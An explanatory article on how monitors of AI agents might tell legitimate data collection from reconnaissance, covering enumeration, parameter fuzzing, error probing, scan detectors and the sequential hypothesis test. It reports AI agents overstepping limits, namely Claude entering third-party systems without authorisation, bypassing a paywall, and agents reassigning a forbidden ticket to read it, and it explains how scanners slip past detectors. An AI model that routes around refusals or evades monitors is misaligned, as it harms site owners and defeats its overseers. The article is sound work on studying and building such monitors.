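# Telling legitimate data collection from reconnaissance when monitoring AI agents

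## Two purposes behind the same requests

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and making its own tool calls. A tool call is a single action that the agent proposes, such as a web request or a shell command; the software around the model runs it and returns the result. People often use agents to gather data from websites and servers. Public databases have gaps in their numbering, search forms accept undocumented values, and error messages are sometimes the best documentation available. So an agent steps through record numbers, varies parameters and reads the errors, as does someone looking for a way into the same server.

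Whoever runs the agent wants to stop an attack in preparation without stopping ordinary research. One tool for this is an action monitor, a program or model that judges an agent's tool calls before or after they run. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, a benchmark for monitors of AI agents that do authorised hacking, write the arrangement down in a form that fits other agents as well. A run starts with the user's request, u. The agent proposes a tool call a₁ and gets back an output o₁, then proposes a₂, and so on until it stops. The trajectory is the full record of the run:

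τ = (u, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ))

A monitor that checks each call before it runs can use the request, the earlier calls and their outputs, and the proposed call. If it returns 0, the call runs. If it returns 1, the software blocks the call and either asks the agent for another or refers the call to a person. A monitor that is itself a language model is usually called a judge.

A monitor that checks requests in advance can block them before they do harm, but it must decide before anyone knows how the server will respond. A monitor that reads finished trajectories has the full record but comes too late to prevent anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the delay. The company, which makes the Claude models, had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into real third-party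 systems without authorisation. That search missed some transcripts, and staff didn't find a fourth case, from January, until August. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, about 2 percent. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

Websites run their own defences, which have access to every visitor's traffic but not to what the agent's user asked for. An action monitor on the agent's side has that request but lacks the site owner's knowledge of what the site is supposed to give out.

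### What counts as reconnaissance

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attackers' methods. It groups techniques under tactics, and MITRE describes a tactic as the "why" of a technique. One tactic is reconnaissance, in which an adversary is trying to "gather information they can use to plan future operations". Some reconnaissance techniques sound like hacking, such as scanning blocks of network addresses, checking whether a server's software version matches a known exploit, or running through a wordlist of likely file names. Others are things that anyone does in a browser, such as searching the victim's own website for department names and staff contact details. Technically, this is the same as a job applicant researching an employer, and only the planned use of the information differs.

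MITRE's catalogue is of limited help to a monitor because its entries start from "the adversary" and so classify the behaviour of a party already assumed to be hostile. Its vocabulary can also mislead, since its tactic called Collection refers to an adversary gathering data of interest to their goal. Legitimate data collection means gathering information for its content, within what the user asked and the target permits. Reconnaissance means gathering information about a system in order to attack it or enter it without permission.

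OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web software security, lists 21 automated threats to websites. The list has separate entries for scraping, footprinting and vulnerability scanning, all of which are relevant to data-gathering agents. *OAT-011 Scraping* covers collecting accessible data for use elsewhere, and notes that a scraper may try to read every accessible path and parameter value. *OAT-018 Footprinting* covers identifying the application's own addresses, parameters and sequences of steps, whereas scraping collects its data. Footprinting can include guessing file names and sending odd inputs, but not exploiting a weakness. Vulnerability scanning covers similar ground in order to find weaknesses, and *OAT-014 Vulnerability Scanning* states that it differs from scraping in its aim.

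The distinction between data and application is useful, and more concrete than anything in MITRE's definition, but the two categories overlap. According to OWASP's entry on scraping, some scrapers want to learn how an application works, and the other names for footprinting include "crawling", which most people would associate with search engines. The list also doesn't separate legitimate activity from illegitimate activity. It includes scraping as a threat, although the entry's examples include comparison shopping, and vulnerability scanning includes "friendly" scans by an authorised scanner.

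An agent can also overreach, which means collecting data with no hostile aim but beyond what the user asked for or the target permits. MITRE's catalogue has no natural place for overreach because it involves no adversary, and OWASP would presumably file most of it under scraping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts incidents into four groups, one of which covers cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the incidents to be minimal, and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. Overreach is awkward for a monitor because the agent's purpose is honest but the violation is real.

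### The records-portal example

The following run is invented, and its requests are as plain as possible. A user asks an agent to collect a county's 2025 restaurant inspection reports, which the county publishes on a records portal.

| Call | What the agent requests | Status code | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The index page | 200 | Links to some of the reports |
| 2 | The documentation | 200 | Instructions for fetching a report by its number |
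| 3–8 | Reports 4101 to 4106, one call each | 200, 404, 200, 404, 404, 200 | Three reports, three blanks |
| 9 | A search in which the parameter "fields" has the value "all", which the documentation does not mention | 400 | An error message that lists the valid fields, "status" among them |
| 10 | The same search with "status" | 200 | A list that shows report 4107 as a draft |
| 11 | Report 4107 | 403 | A refusal |
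| 12, if the agent stops | Nothing: it gives the user the reports it has and mentions the draft it could not get | – | – |
| 12, if the agent goes around | Report 4107 through an older address that does not check logins | 200 | The draft |

The three-digit status codes are part of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use. According to Mozilla's *HTTP response status codes*, codes from 200 to 299 mark success and codes from 400 to 499 mark an error on the sender's side. A 200 means that the request worked, a 400 that the server could not process the request as written, and a 404 that the server found nothing at that address. A 403 means that the server understood the request but refused it. Mozilla's *403 Forbidden* adds that logging in again makes no difference and that repeating the same request should also fail. An agent still trying to get report 4107 after call 11 therefore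 has to change something, for example by requesting the report through the older address.

Status codes are limited evidence of what exists on a site and what its owner permits. Mozilla notes that a site's owner may send a 404 instead of a 403 to hide the fact that a resource exists. The 404s among calls 3 to 8 could therefore be gaps in the numbering or hidden reports. Gaps seem more likely here, since the portal openly refuses the draft, but neither the agent nor its monitor can be sure. The 200 at the end of the run is easier to misread. It shows that the old address delivered the file, but no status code can show whether the county meant that address to deliver drafts to strangers.

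Calls 3 to 11 could come from a diligent research assistant or an intruder. The assistant would try the neighbouring report numbers because the index is incomplete, ask for all fields because the user wants complete records, and follow up the draft because it might be a 2025 report. An intruder would try the numbers to learn how the portal assigns them (enumeration), send a strange value to see what information the error contains (parameter fuzzing and error probing), and ask for the draft to find out where access is restricted. The requests can be identical, and HTTP makes the two purposes slightly harder to tell apart. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the protocol's current standard, describes HTTP as stateless, which means that each request can be understood without the ones before it. Call 9, captured alone, may therefore contain no trace of calls 1 to 8, let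 alone the user's request.

### Three questions inside "intent"

Asking the monitor to distinguish the two readings by intent is ambiguous, because "intent" covers at least three questions that can have different answers in the same run.

In the example, the user asks for inspection reports from 2025. The text of the request is good but limited evidence of what the user wants. It leaves unclear whether drafts count, and a user planning a break-in could make the same request.

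A monitor can judge what an agent is trying to do by asking what goal its calls serve, without taking a view on the machine's inner life. Normally that goal is the user's, but it can differ. The agent may treat "collect the reports" as permission to get every report by any route that works, or text that an attacker planted on a web page may have given it a new task partway through. The calls are evidence of the goal, and so is whatever the agent writes about its reasons.

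Only the county, or whoever runs the portal on its behalf, can say what access is permitted. The user's wishes and the agent's good purpose can't replace the county's consent. Evidence of what is permitted comes from the documentation, the terms of use and any access barrier, meaning anything that restricts who may reach the data, such as a login, a token, a fee or a refusal like the one at call 11. People can dispute the answer even after the fact. Curi and Isenstadt reported on one such case in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (2026). State officials replied that the data was free on a public site, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026).

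Real cases show how widely the answers can differ. In an authorised penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its own systems. The user wants to find weaknesses, the agent looks for them, and the owner has agreed to this. The traffic may look more hostile than anything in the records-portal example, but it is legitimate only while it stays within the agreed bounds. Caldwell and colleagues point out that the same tool call can be in or out of scope depending on which machine it touches and the context it runs in. The four break-ins that Anthropic investigated were different. They happened during cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. The people running the tests did not intend to attack any real company, and the owners of the systems Claude entered had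 not given permission.

Suppose the agent at the portal goes around the refusal at call 12. The user asked for reports and might be pleased, and as far as anyone can tell, the agent is still collecting them. But the county refused access to the draft and the agent took it anyway. That is overreach, and a monitor that checks only for hostile aims would let it through. Now suppose a user wants the portal's layout in order to break into it next week, and the agent makes only calls 1 to 8. Those calls are reconnaissance, but a monitor that checks only for permission would let them through because the county permits every one.

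### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Evaluating a monitor requires a definition of a violation. Here it means a tool call outside the scope of the task, which is the set of targets, actions and data that the task allows. Reconnaissance against a system that nobody has agreed to have tested is a violation, and so is overreach. Deciding which calls qualify takes human judgement. For ScopeJudge, five professional penetration testers each labelled all 4,897 tool calls, and the majority verdict counted as the truth. They had seen the entire run up to each call, including the agent's own reasoning, but were unanimous on only 88.1 percent of the calls.

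Four quantities then describe the situation.

- The base rate is the share of all monitored actions that are in fact violations.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged actions that are in fact violations.
- Recall is the share of violations that the monitor flags.

ScopeJudge illustrates these measures. The base rate was 7.7 percent, or about 377 violations, although the tasks were designed so that the shortest way to the goal led out of scope. One of the judges that Caldwell and colleagues recommend, the openly downloadable model GLM-5.2, saw the user's request and the agent's earlier calls but not their outputs. Its recall was 87 percent, so it caught about 329 violations and missed about 48. Its precision was 50 percent, so about 327 more of its flags fell on harmless calls. There were about 4,520 harmless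 calls in all, so those same 327 mistakes give a false positive rate of 7 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this monitor leaves 93 percent of harmless calls alone, even though half its alarms are false.

The two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If a monitor that checks actions in advance misses a violation, the violation takes place. A false alarm interrupts a legitimate task and takes up someone's time, and Caldwell and colleagues worry that enough false alarms will lead reviewers to approve without reading.

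A crude monitor for the records-portal example could read the finished run and flag every call that returned a code in the 400s, on the theory that honest visitors seldom hit errors. In the version where the agent goes around the refusal, if call 12 is counted as the only violation, the base rate is one in twelve. The monitor flags calls 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11, all harmless by this count, so its false positive rate is five in eleven. It doesn't flag call 12, which returned a 200, so its precision and recall are both zero.

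## Enumeration, parameter fuzzing and error probing

In the records-portal example, calls 3 to 8 enumerate report numbers, call 9 fuzzes a parameter, and call 10 uses the resulting error message. A collector and an intruder learn different things from the same replies.

### Enumeration

The simplest form of enumeration is paging through record numbers. The agent repeats one request, changing only the number, and the server returns a record, reports that it found nothing, or refuses. A collector gets the records and learns which numbers are missing, which helps it judge whether the collection is complete. An intruder learns how the site assigns numbers and whether it checks each visitor's permission for each record. Some sites protect private records only by leaving them out of the index, so anyone who guesses the number can read them.

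In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) sampled TikTok posts by enumerating their IDs. TikTok offers no way to draw a random sample, so they worked out how it builds each 64-bit ID. The first 32 bits record the time in seconds, the next ten appear to record the milliseconds, and some of the rest seem to depend on the datacentre. That left 504 possible IDs for every millisecond, or about 1.8 billion for the one hour they sampled in full. They requested all of these, plus the IDs for one minute of each hour in a day, which took five months. Only 0.8 percent of the IDs matched a post that existed or had once existed. From the results they estimated that people made 269 million posts that day. An intruder looking for private posts might well start by enumerating IDs in the same way.

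This kind of research is fairly common. *TubeCensus* (2026) explains that YouTube's public interface doesn't offer random sampling either, so some researchers query random video identifiers, which takes a great deal of computation. In *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (2018), the researchers generated random five-character strings, searched YouTube for identifiers that began with them, and retrieved 515,999 videos.

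An agent can also guess web addresses that no page links to, by trying likely names such as "archive" or "export". Most guesses return a 404. A collector may find a bulk download that the index omits, while an intruder hopes to find backup copies, configuration files or an administrator's login page. The guessed names can help distinguish the two. Li, Amin Azad and colleagues (2023), in *Scan Me If You Can*, recorded the traffic of 12 vulnerability scanners, programs that test websites for weaknesses. One scanner requested many files with endings typical of backup copies, and another used words associated with password files, neither of which is likely to lead to a restaurant inspection report.

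Subdomains are host names under a site's main domain, and organisations often use them for separate departments or test systems. An agent can guess common names and look up whether they exist, or read them in public logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption. *Uninvited Guests* describes an experiment that created 4,657 certificates for host names that had never existed before. Over ten weeks these attracted 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 network addresses, and the bots' intentions appeared to vary. From such a log, a collector may learn that a county's health department has its own data server, while an intruder may learn of a forgotten test server with weak protection. Reading the log sends nothing to the county, so its defences can't detect it, but an action monitor on the agent's side can.

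### Parameter fuzzing

A parameter is a named value in a request, such as the year in a search. Many websites fetch their data through an interface that has no public documentation. An agent can work out how such an interface behaves by changing one parameter at a time and comparing the replies. The number of results may change, or the server may ignore the new value or return an error. A collector learns the field names, the date format and how many results fit in one reply. An intruder learns the same things but also looks for parameters that control access or that the server passes to its database or file system.

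Documentation can also reveal more than a collector needs. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether hacking agents stay within stated limits, describes a mock helpdesk with a ticket that the agent's account may not read. A documentation file on the site lists several internal addresses, including one that reassigns tickets. In a run without restrictions, the agent read the file, tried to open the ticket and got a 403 error, used the internal address to assign the ticket to itself, and then read it. When the instructions forbade changing a ticket's owner, the agent in some runs found the same file and stopped there, so reading the documentation did not indicate what the agent would do next.

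Testing input handling means sending values the software may not expect, such as an empty field, a negative number or unusual punctuation. A collector might check whether an empty search returns everything, or whether the search handles accented names. An intruder looks for places where the software treats a visitor's input as part of its own commands, which may let the intruder run commands of their own.

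### Error probing

Error messages exist to help people correct their requests. A collector whose search fails may learn that the date is in the wrong format or that a field has a different name. An intruder can use the same message to learn which software and version the server runs and where it stores its files. If a login form gives different errors for a wrong password and an unknown user, anyone can find out who has an account.

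The portal's error message at call 9 lists "status" among the valid fields. A collector needs that field to separate final reports from drafts, but an intruder could infer from it that the server holds unpublished material.

Error messages can be research data. Steel and colleagues received different messages from TikTok for different kinds of missing post. Of all the posts that had ever existed in their sample, about 23 percent had been deleted, another 23 percent were private, and 7 percent were under review. They published these figures as evidence of how TikTok manages its content. Someone interested in a particular person could use the same messages to confirm that a hidden post exists.

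### Sorting crawlers from scanners automatically

Researchers have trained classifiers to detect scanners in web traffic, and many report accuracy above 90 percent. But the harmless traffic in these tests rarely resembles an agent trying to download every item in a numbered archive.

For *ScanWars* (2025), Kaleli, Li and colleagues had access to logs from nearly 100,000 networks. One model in their system reads only the path and query of a web address, which is everything after the host name. In a test on a million harmless addresses and 2,401 scanning addresses, its recall was 88 percent at a false positive rate of about 0.01 percent. Those are very good figures, but the scanning addresses matched known attack signatures or contained commands typical of malicious payloads. Someone requesting valid report numbers one after another would send neither. Kaleli and colleagues also note that some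 signature matches were ambiguous, since a request for a certain server's metrics page could be benign.

For their own classifier, Li and colleagues compared 240 scanner runs with 159 sessions in which hired people used the same two test websites. The classifier judged 15 requests at a time. It reached 92 percent accuracy from web addresses alone, 98 percent with HTTP headers added, and 99.3 percent with all features, including technical traces of the visitor's software. When they trained it on one site and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 91.4 percent, which they considered too low for automatic blocking. The hired people read articles, searched and posted comments, so a separate check on search engines is more relevant to data-gathering agents. In that check, the classifier cleared 408 of 411 network addresses. But search engines mostly request pages that exist, which an agent looking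 for unlisted reports can't do.

*Detection of Vulnerability Scanning Using Features of Collective Accesses*, by Kuze, Ishikura and colleagues, makes almost exactly the comparison that a monitor needs. They used logs from 2013 and 2014 from 37 honeypots, which are decoy servers that record whoever contacts them. They trained a classifier to separate crawlers, which collect pages for search engines, from other visitors. They had labelled half of the other visitors' requests as scanning.

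| What the classifier used | Crawler requests it recognised | Other requests it mistook for crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Each request and its reply | 82.6% | 7.1% |
| The same, plus the source's behaviour across all the honeypots | 97.0% | 4.1% |

The added features included the timing of requests and whether a visitor worked through the servers in numerical order. Kuze and colleagues also tried to separate scans from the remaining traffic. But they had defined a scan partly by its error rate and by how rarely the visitor returned to the same server, so this second test can't show whether such features reveal a visitor's purpose.

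Live traffic is harder to label. In *Detecting Web Application DAST Attacks with Machine Learning*, Shahrivar, Millar and Shereen grouped suspicious events from three working web applications into 60-second windows for each visitor. On average, their models missed 6 percent of the scanner windows and had an F1 score of 0.94, which combines precision and recall. They assumed an unskilled attacker running a standard scanner on its default settings. Ordinary crawlers also appeared among the suspicious events because they often triggered the sensor for status codes in the 400s.

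In the most recent study, which tested AI agents directly, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the encrypted network traffic of 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 existing classifiers, which could use the size and timing of data packets but not their contents. All 13 exceeded 90 percent accuracy. But the test set held 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that called every run harmless would also have scored 90.4 percent. Seven of the classifiers caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. The classifiers did best on attacks against a web application, where scanning leaves distinct traffic. Four caught nearly all of those attacks but none of the runs in which agents wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox, because that traffic looked like ordinary programming. The harmless runs covered question answering, weighing scientific evidence, coding and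 operating applications, so the test probably reveals little about whether classifiers can tell quiet probing from bulk collection.

Other datasets have the same gap. For web attacks, *TrafficInstruct* (2026) lists homepage visits, searches, requests for static files or interface data, and failed logins as its benign traffic, but not innocent enumeration. *Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (2025) cleaned an existing dataset by removing attack types that couldn't be identified from the request. It removed password guessing because it looked the same as normal logins, and another type because the evidence was in the server's response. This is a sensible way to clean data, but a classifier tested on what remains isn't tested on the hardest cases.

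A classifier can also identify the type of visitor accurately without identifying its purpose. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents one that tells AI agents, people and three conventional crawlers apart by their technical fingerprints. A site owner may find that useful, but the same agent software can collect reports for one user and look for weaknesses for another. Labels such as "good bot" and "bad bot" don't reliably separate these purposes either. In the talk *Good Bot, Bad Bot*, Nikiforakis, who worked on the 12-scanner study, counts scraping as a malicious activity. A classifier trained on such labels could therefore learn to flag a good deal of legitimate collection.

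Web logs also omit some of the data sent to a site. *FlowSH* (2026) reports that the widely used Apache server by default logs the values in GET requests, which are part of the web address, but not the content of POST requests, which is usually what a visitor typed into a form. An action monitor doesn't have this problem because it reads the agent's whole tool call.

### Seven surface features

A monitor could still look for individual features that seem suspicious. Each of the following carries some information, but each also appears in some legitimate data collection and is missing from some reconnaissance.

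Request values taken from the site's own pages suggest interest in its content, while values from a generic word list suggest a search for weaknesses. Of the 12 scanners that Li, Amin Azad and colleagues tested, four sent largely the same requests to both websites. The other eight adapted to the site. Scanners of that type usually crawl a site first and build their tests from what they find. The YouTube researchers, though, used random strings that didn't come from any page.

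**Control characters**, which here means characters that software may read as instructions instead of text, are a reasonable warning sign, especially in long and elaborate combinations. But many databases treat an apostrophe as one, and a user may want the inspection report for a restaurant called O'Malley's. A scanner can also work without them. Kuze and colleagues observed that scanning hosts usually sent harmless values to the programs they were checking, whereas Google's crawler tried a variety of inputs.

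**Whether a visitor keeps the content does not reliably show its purpose.** Someone mapping a server may need to know only that a page exists, and can use HTTP's HEAD method to request the page's headers without its content. But programs that check websites for broken links also use HEAD, and an intruder who wants customer records will keep everything. Light, read-only requests are hard to interpret in any case. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports that the early traffic to a decoy server for language models consisted mainly of such requests for basic information, and warns against dismissing it all as non-malicious scanning.

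**Breadth across hosts.** Scanners often try many servers in search of one with a particular flaw, but search engines also visit many servers. In *InferD* (2026), an eight-week trial of another decoy for AI servers, a substantial share of the visitors belonged to recognised services that scan the whole internet. A determined attacker may have only one target, and Kaleli and colleagues give banks and government websites as typical examples.

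**Rate.** Scanners can send hundreds of thousands of requests in a run, but their request counts can overlap with those of ordinary browsing. Li, Amin Azad and colleagues found that loading a popular website's home page takes an average of 132 requests. Their hired visitors to the WordPress test site sent a median of 592 requests in about 16 minutes, while one scanner built for WordPress made only 168 requests in a complete run. In the *InferD* trial, 71 percent of sources sent a single request. The next section covers statistical tests that network defenders have developed to use rates and failures more carefully.

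**Share of errors.** In the 12-scanner study, the share of a scanner's requests that returned a 404 ranged from 0 to 98.67 percent. Three scanners produced no 404s, although one was an outdated academic tool that stopped after 32 requests. Scanner designers have reason to reduce errors, since failed requests waste time. *Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (2025) describes a scanner that makes fewer erroneous requests than most others. By contrast, more than 99 percent of the TikTok researchers' guesses missed.

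**Behaviour after a refusal or a rate limit.** This is probably the most useful of the seven features, but whether an agent continues or stops is not enough to classify it. Well-behaved programs often wait and retry when a server tells them to slow down. In the restricted version of the helpdesk task, the agent was allowed to keep testing whether its account could read the forbidden ticket, because the user had asked for that test. An attacker who wants to know where a site restricts access has the answer as soon as the 403 arrives, and can leave. Most scanners also let their users lower the request rate, which helps the scan stay under a limit.

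Reaching the refused item by another route, as the agent does in one version of call 12, is a much stronger sign of a violation, though not of hostility. Across eight models, Caldwell and colleagues estimated that agents crossed a stated boundary in 13 to 66 percent of restricted runs, none of which involved an attacker. The tasks offered no permitted way to succeed, so the rates should be lower in ordinary work.

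| Feature that looks hostile | Innocent case that shows it | Hostile case that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Values from outside the site's pages | Random identifiers used to sample YouTube | A scanner that crawls the site first |
| Control characters | A search for "O'Malley's" | A scan that sends only ordinary values |
| Only existence noted | A broken-link checker | A thief copying customer records |
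| Many hosts | A search engine | An attack on one bank |
| High rate | A browser loading a busy home page | A single probing request |
| Many errors | The TikTok sampling by Steel and colleagues | A scanner that follows valid links |
| Carrying on after a refusal or rate limit | An authorised test of access controls | An intruder who notes the 403 and leaves |

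## How network scan detectors decide

Network defenders have long had to make decisions based on weak signs such as rates and errors. The problem they usually face is the port scan, in which someone contacts many addresses on a network to find out which machines offer a particular service. (A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine; web servers normally use 80 or 443.) A port scan is a form of enumeration that goes through machines instead of record numbers. The detector uses a log of who tried to connect to what and whether each attempt succeeded, and it should identify a scanner before the scanner has learned much.

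### Counting targets in a time window

The simplest detector counts how many different machines a source contacts within a fixed period and raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) traces the method to the Network Security Monitor, a 1990 program that flagged any source contacting more than 15 machines within the period. Snort, a later intrusion detection program, by default flagged a source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds.

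Anyone who knows the window can stay under the limit by slowing down. A scanner that tries one address every 20 seconds never reaches five in a minute, but it still tries 4,320 in a day. A search engine's crawler can set off the alarm by visiting a network that has several web servers. A proxy, which passes on requests from many people, can also set it off because all their traffic comes from one address. A longer window catches slower scans but also gives busy legitimate clients more time to reach the limit.

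Counting only failures helps, since ordinary visitors seldom try to reach machines that don't exist. Bro, another intrusion detection program, did this for common services such as the web. The two laboratories that Jung and colleagues studied set its limit at 20 addresses. They had few false alarms, but a scanner could fail to reach 19 addresses without being noticed.

A sensible limit also depends on the size of the network. Researchers often study scanning with a network telescope, a block of unused addresses that receives only unsolicited traffic. Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman (2014), in *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning*, used a telescope of 5.5 million addresses and counted a source as a scanner if it contacted at least 100 of them at an estimated rate of at least ten packets per second across the whole Internet. Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues (2024), in *Have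 you SYN me?*, had only about 71,500 addresses and raised the minimum rate to 100 packets per second to keep out noise. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) compares telescopes with between 336 and more than 10 million addresses, and sets a separate limit for each at the point where the curve of scanner volume bends most sharply. It had no labelled scans to test these limits against, so it checked them against public blocklists and a list of research scanners.

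### The sequential test

Jung and colleagues looked for a better signal in 24-hour connection logs from the two laboratories, and found that the share of connections that failed was much more useful than the number. The number did not separate known scanners and worms from other visitors, because scanners worked at very different speeds. Most of the other visitors either reached every machine they tried or reached none. Scanners have to guess which machines to try, so they tend to fail more often than legitimate visitors, who usually have the name of a working server.

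Jung and colleagues built a test called Threshold Random Walk on this difference. It compares the hypothesis that a source is benign (H₀) with the hypothesis that it is a scanner (H₁). The source's first contact with each machine counts as one attempt, which either succeeds or fails. The probability of success is θ₀ for a benign source and θ₁ for a scanner, with θ₀ greater than θ₁. Jung and colleagues set θ₁ at 0.2 and θ₀ at 0.8. Almost all benign users in their logs had no failures, but the researchers chose a lower θ₀ to reduce false alarms about crawlers and proxies.

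After each attempt, the test updates a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(outcomes so far | H₁) / P(outcomes so far | H₀)

The ratio starts at 1. If the attempts are independent, each new outcome multiplies it by a fixed factor. A failure has probability 0.8 for a scanner and 0.2 for a benign source, so it multiplies the ratio by 4. A success has probability 0.2 for a scanner and 0.8 for a benign source, so it divides the ratio by 4. After f failures and s successes, therefore:

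Λ = 4ᶠ⁻ˢ

The test labels the source a scanner when Λ reaches an upper threshold, η₁, and benign when Λ falls to a lower one, η₀. While Λ is between the two, the test waits for another attempt. The thresholds follow from two probabilities the operator chooses: α, the highest acceptable probability of flagging a benign source, and β, the lowest acceptable probability of detecting a scanner.

To derive the upper threshold, take any sequence of outcomes that ends in a scanner verdict. When the test stops, that sequence is at least η₁ times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. This holds for every such sequence, so it also holds for their total. The probability of detecting a scanner is therefore at least η₁ times the probability of flagging a benign source, which means that η₁ can be no larger than the first probability divided by the second. The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed sequential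 testing in the 1940s, showed that the chosen values can stand in for the real probabilities. The same reasoning gives the lower threshold:

η₁ = β / α  and  η₀ = (1 − β) / (1 − α)

With α at 0.01 and β at 0.99, the thresholds are 99 and about 0.01. The approximation adds little error, because the real probability of a false alarm is at most 1/η₁, or 0.0101, if the model is right.

Since 4³ is 64 and 4⁴ is 256, the test flags a source as soon as its failures outnumber its successes by four, and clears it when its successes outnumber its failures by four. It should need an average of 5.4 attempts to catch a scanner, or 11.8 if 40 percent of the scanner's guesses succeed instead of 20 percent, because scanners are then harder to tell from benign visitors. The calculation doesn't include time, so slowing down doesn't help a scanner.

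Jung and colleagues compared the test with Bro and Snort on sources that had contacted at least four machines. These are the results from the larger laboratory:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Average machines contacted before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 96.3% | 96.0% | 4.1 |
| Bro, with a limit of 20 | 100% | 15.0% | 21.4 |
| Snort, default settings | 61.5% | 12.6% | 14.1 |

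The difference in recall is less impressive than it looks. Of the 813 sources counted as scanners, 692 were labeled that way because more than 80 percent of the machines they contacted had not accepted the connection. The test measures nearly the same thing, and Jung and colleagues admit that their argument is "nearly circular". The other 121 were scanners that Bro had already flagged. The sequential test also caught all of these, after about four machines instead of 21, which is better evidence that it works.

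In the main run at the same laboratory, the test flagged 33 of 2,811 benign sources, or 1.2 percent, slightly above the 1 percent target. Of these, 29 were crawlers and proxies. Three others were machines that sent a routine query back after a laboratory computer contacted them, and the laboratory's machines rejected the query. Jung and colleagues propose keeping a record of such "friendly hosts", which would prevent these three false alarms without changing the probabilities or thresholds. How often an alarm is right also depends on the base rate, which the next section covers.

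Later researchers adapted the test to other conditions. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, applied sequential testing to the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations, since a fast-spreading worm has an unusually high rate. Alsaleh and van Oorschot, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, reconsidered the test for networks where machines and services come and go, so legitimate visitors' connections may fail more often.

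The test is easy to evade. An attacker who knows some working servers can contact them between guesses, and each success cancels a failure. If successes and failures strictly alternate, the test never reaches a decision. An attacker can also divide the scan among many source addresses so that none makes four attempts. Jung and colleagues left such distributed scans to future work, and Griffioen and colleagues report that scans using more than one machine have since become more common.

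### The sequential test on the records portal

All the calls in the records-portal example go to one server, and even a 404 arrives over a working connection, so the original test would count one successful contact and ignore the rest. One way to adapt the test to an agent's web requests is to count each call as an attempt, treat codes in the 200s as successes and codes in the 400s as failures, and keep the same probabilities and thresholds.

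| Call | Status code | Ratio after the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 200 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 200 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 404 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 200 | 1/64 |
| 6 | 404 | 1/16 |
| 7 | 404 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 200 | 1/16 |
| 9 | 400 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 200 | 1/16 |
| 11 | 403 | 1/4 |

After six successes and five failures the ratio is 1/4, well between the two thresholds, so the test has not decided. That seems fair given the evidence, but the result depends heavily on the order of the calls. If report 4102 had existed, call 4 would have taken the ratio to 1/256. The test would have cleared the agent and stopped, so no later call would have counted, including the refusal at call 11. If the agent had instead started with four report numbers that happened to be missing, the ratio would have reached 256 and the test would have flagged the agent as a scanner.

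This test misses call 12, as the crude monitor in the first section did. Call 12 is the one call that breaks the rules, but because the older address returned a 200, the test counts it as evidence of good behaviour and lowers the ratio from 1/4 to 1/16. Giving a 403 more weight than a 404 would make the test more sensitive to call 11, but call 12 would still lower the ratio.

The assumed success rate of 0.8 is also doubtful here. It may suit visitors to a network, but half of the portal's report numbers came back blank. If θ₀ were 0.5, a failure would multiply the ratio by only 1.6 and a success would multiply it by 0.4. A scanner verdict would then require ten failures in a row from the start. The run would still be undecided after eleven calls, with a ratio of about 0.04.

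No setting of the test works for some legitimate collection. When Steel and colleagues sampled TikTok by guessing IDs, at least 99.2 percent of the guesses matched nothing. At that rate, there is about a 97 percent chance that the first four guesses all fail, which is enough for the test to flag the researchers under its original settings. Lowering θ₀, the success rate expected of benign visitors, doesn't help, because the test requires benign visitors to succeed more often than hostile ones, and an intruder guessing the same IDs would succeed at least as often as the researchers.

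The test detects guessing, which is a reasonable sign of hostility in a port scan because few legitimate visitors need to guess which machines exist. But an agent looking for unlisted reports has to guess, no matter who it is working for.

### Who scans the Internet legitimately

Even among port scanners, guessing is an imperfect sign of hostile intent. Jung and colleagues noted that some search engines scan ports to find web servers to index. They wrote that whether to treat this as benign "will ultimately be a policy decision", which depends on whether the site wants the public to know about its servers.

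Since then, scanning the whole Internet has become a standard research method. ZMap, a free program released in 2013, and its competitor Masscan cut the time needed to cover every address in IPv4, the older and smaller of the Internet's two address systems, from months to minutes. In January 2014, Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman recorded 10.8 million scans of various sizes. The University of Michigan was scanning regularly to study the certificates that secure websites, and Ruhr University Bochum was looking for servers that attackers could misuse to flood others with traffic. Shodan, a search engine for Internet-connected devices, sent an estimated 209 billion probes that month from six servers.

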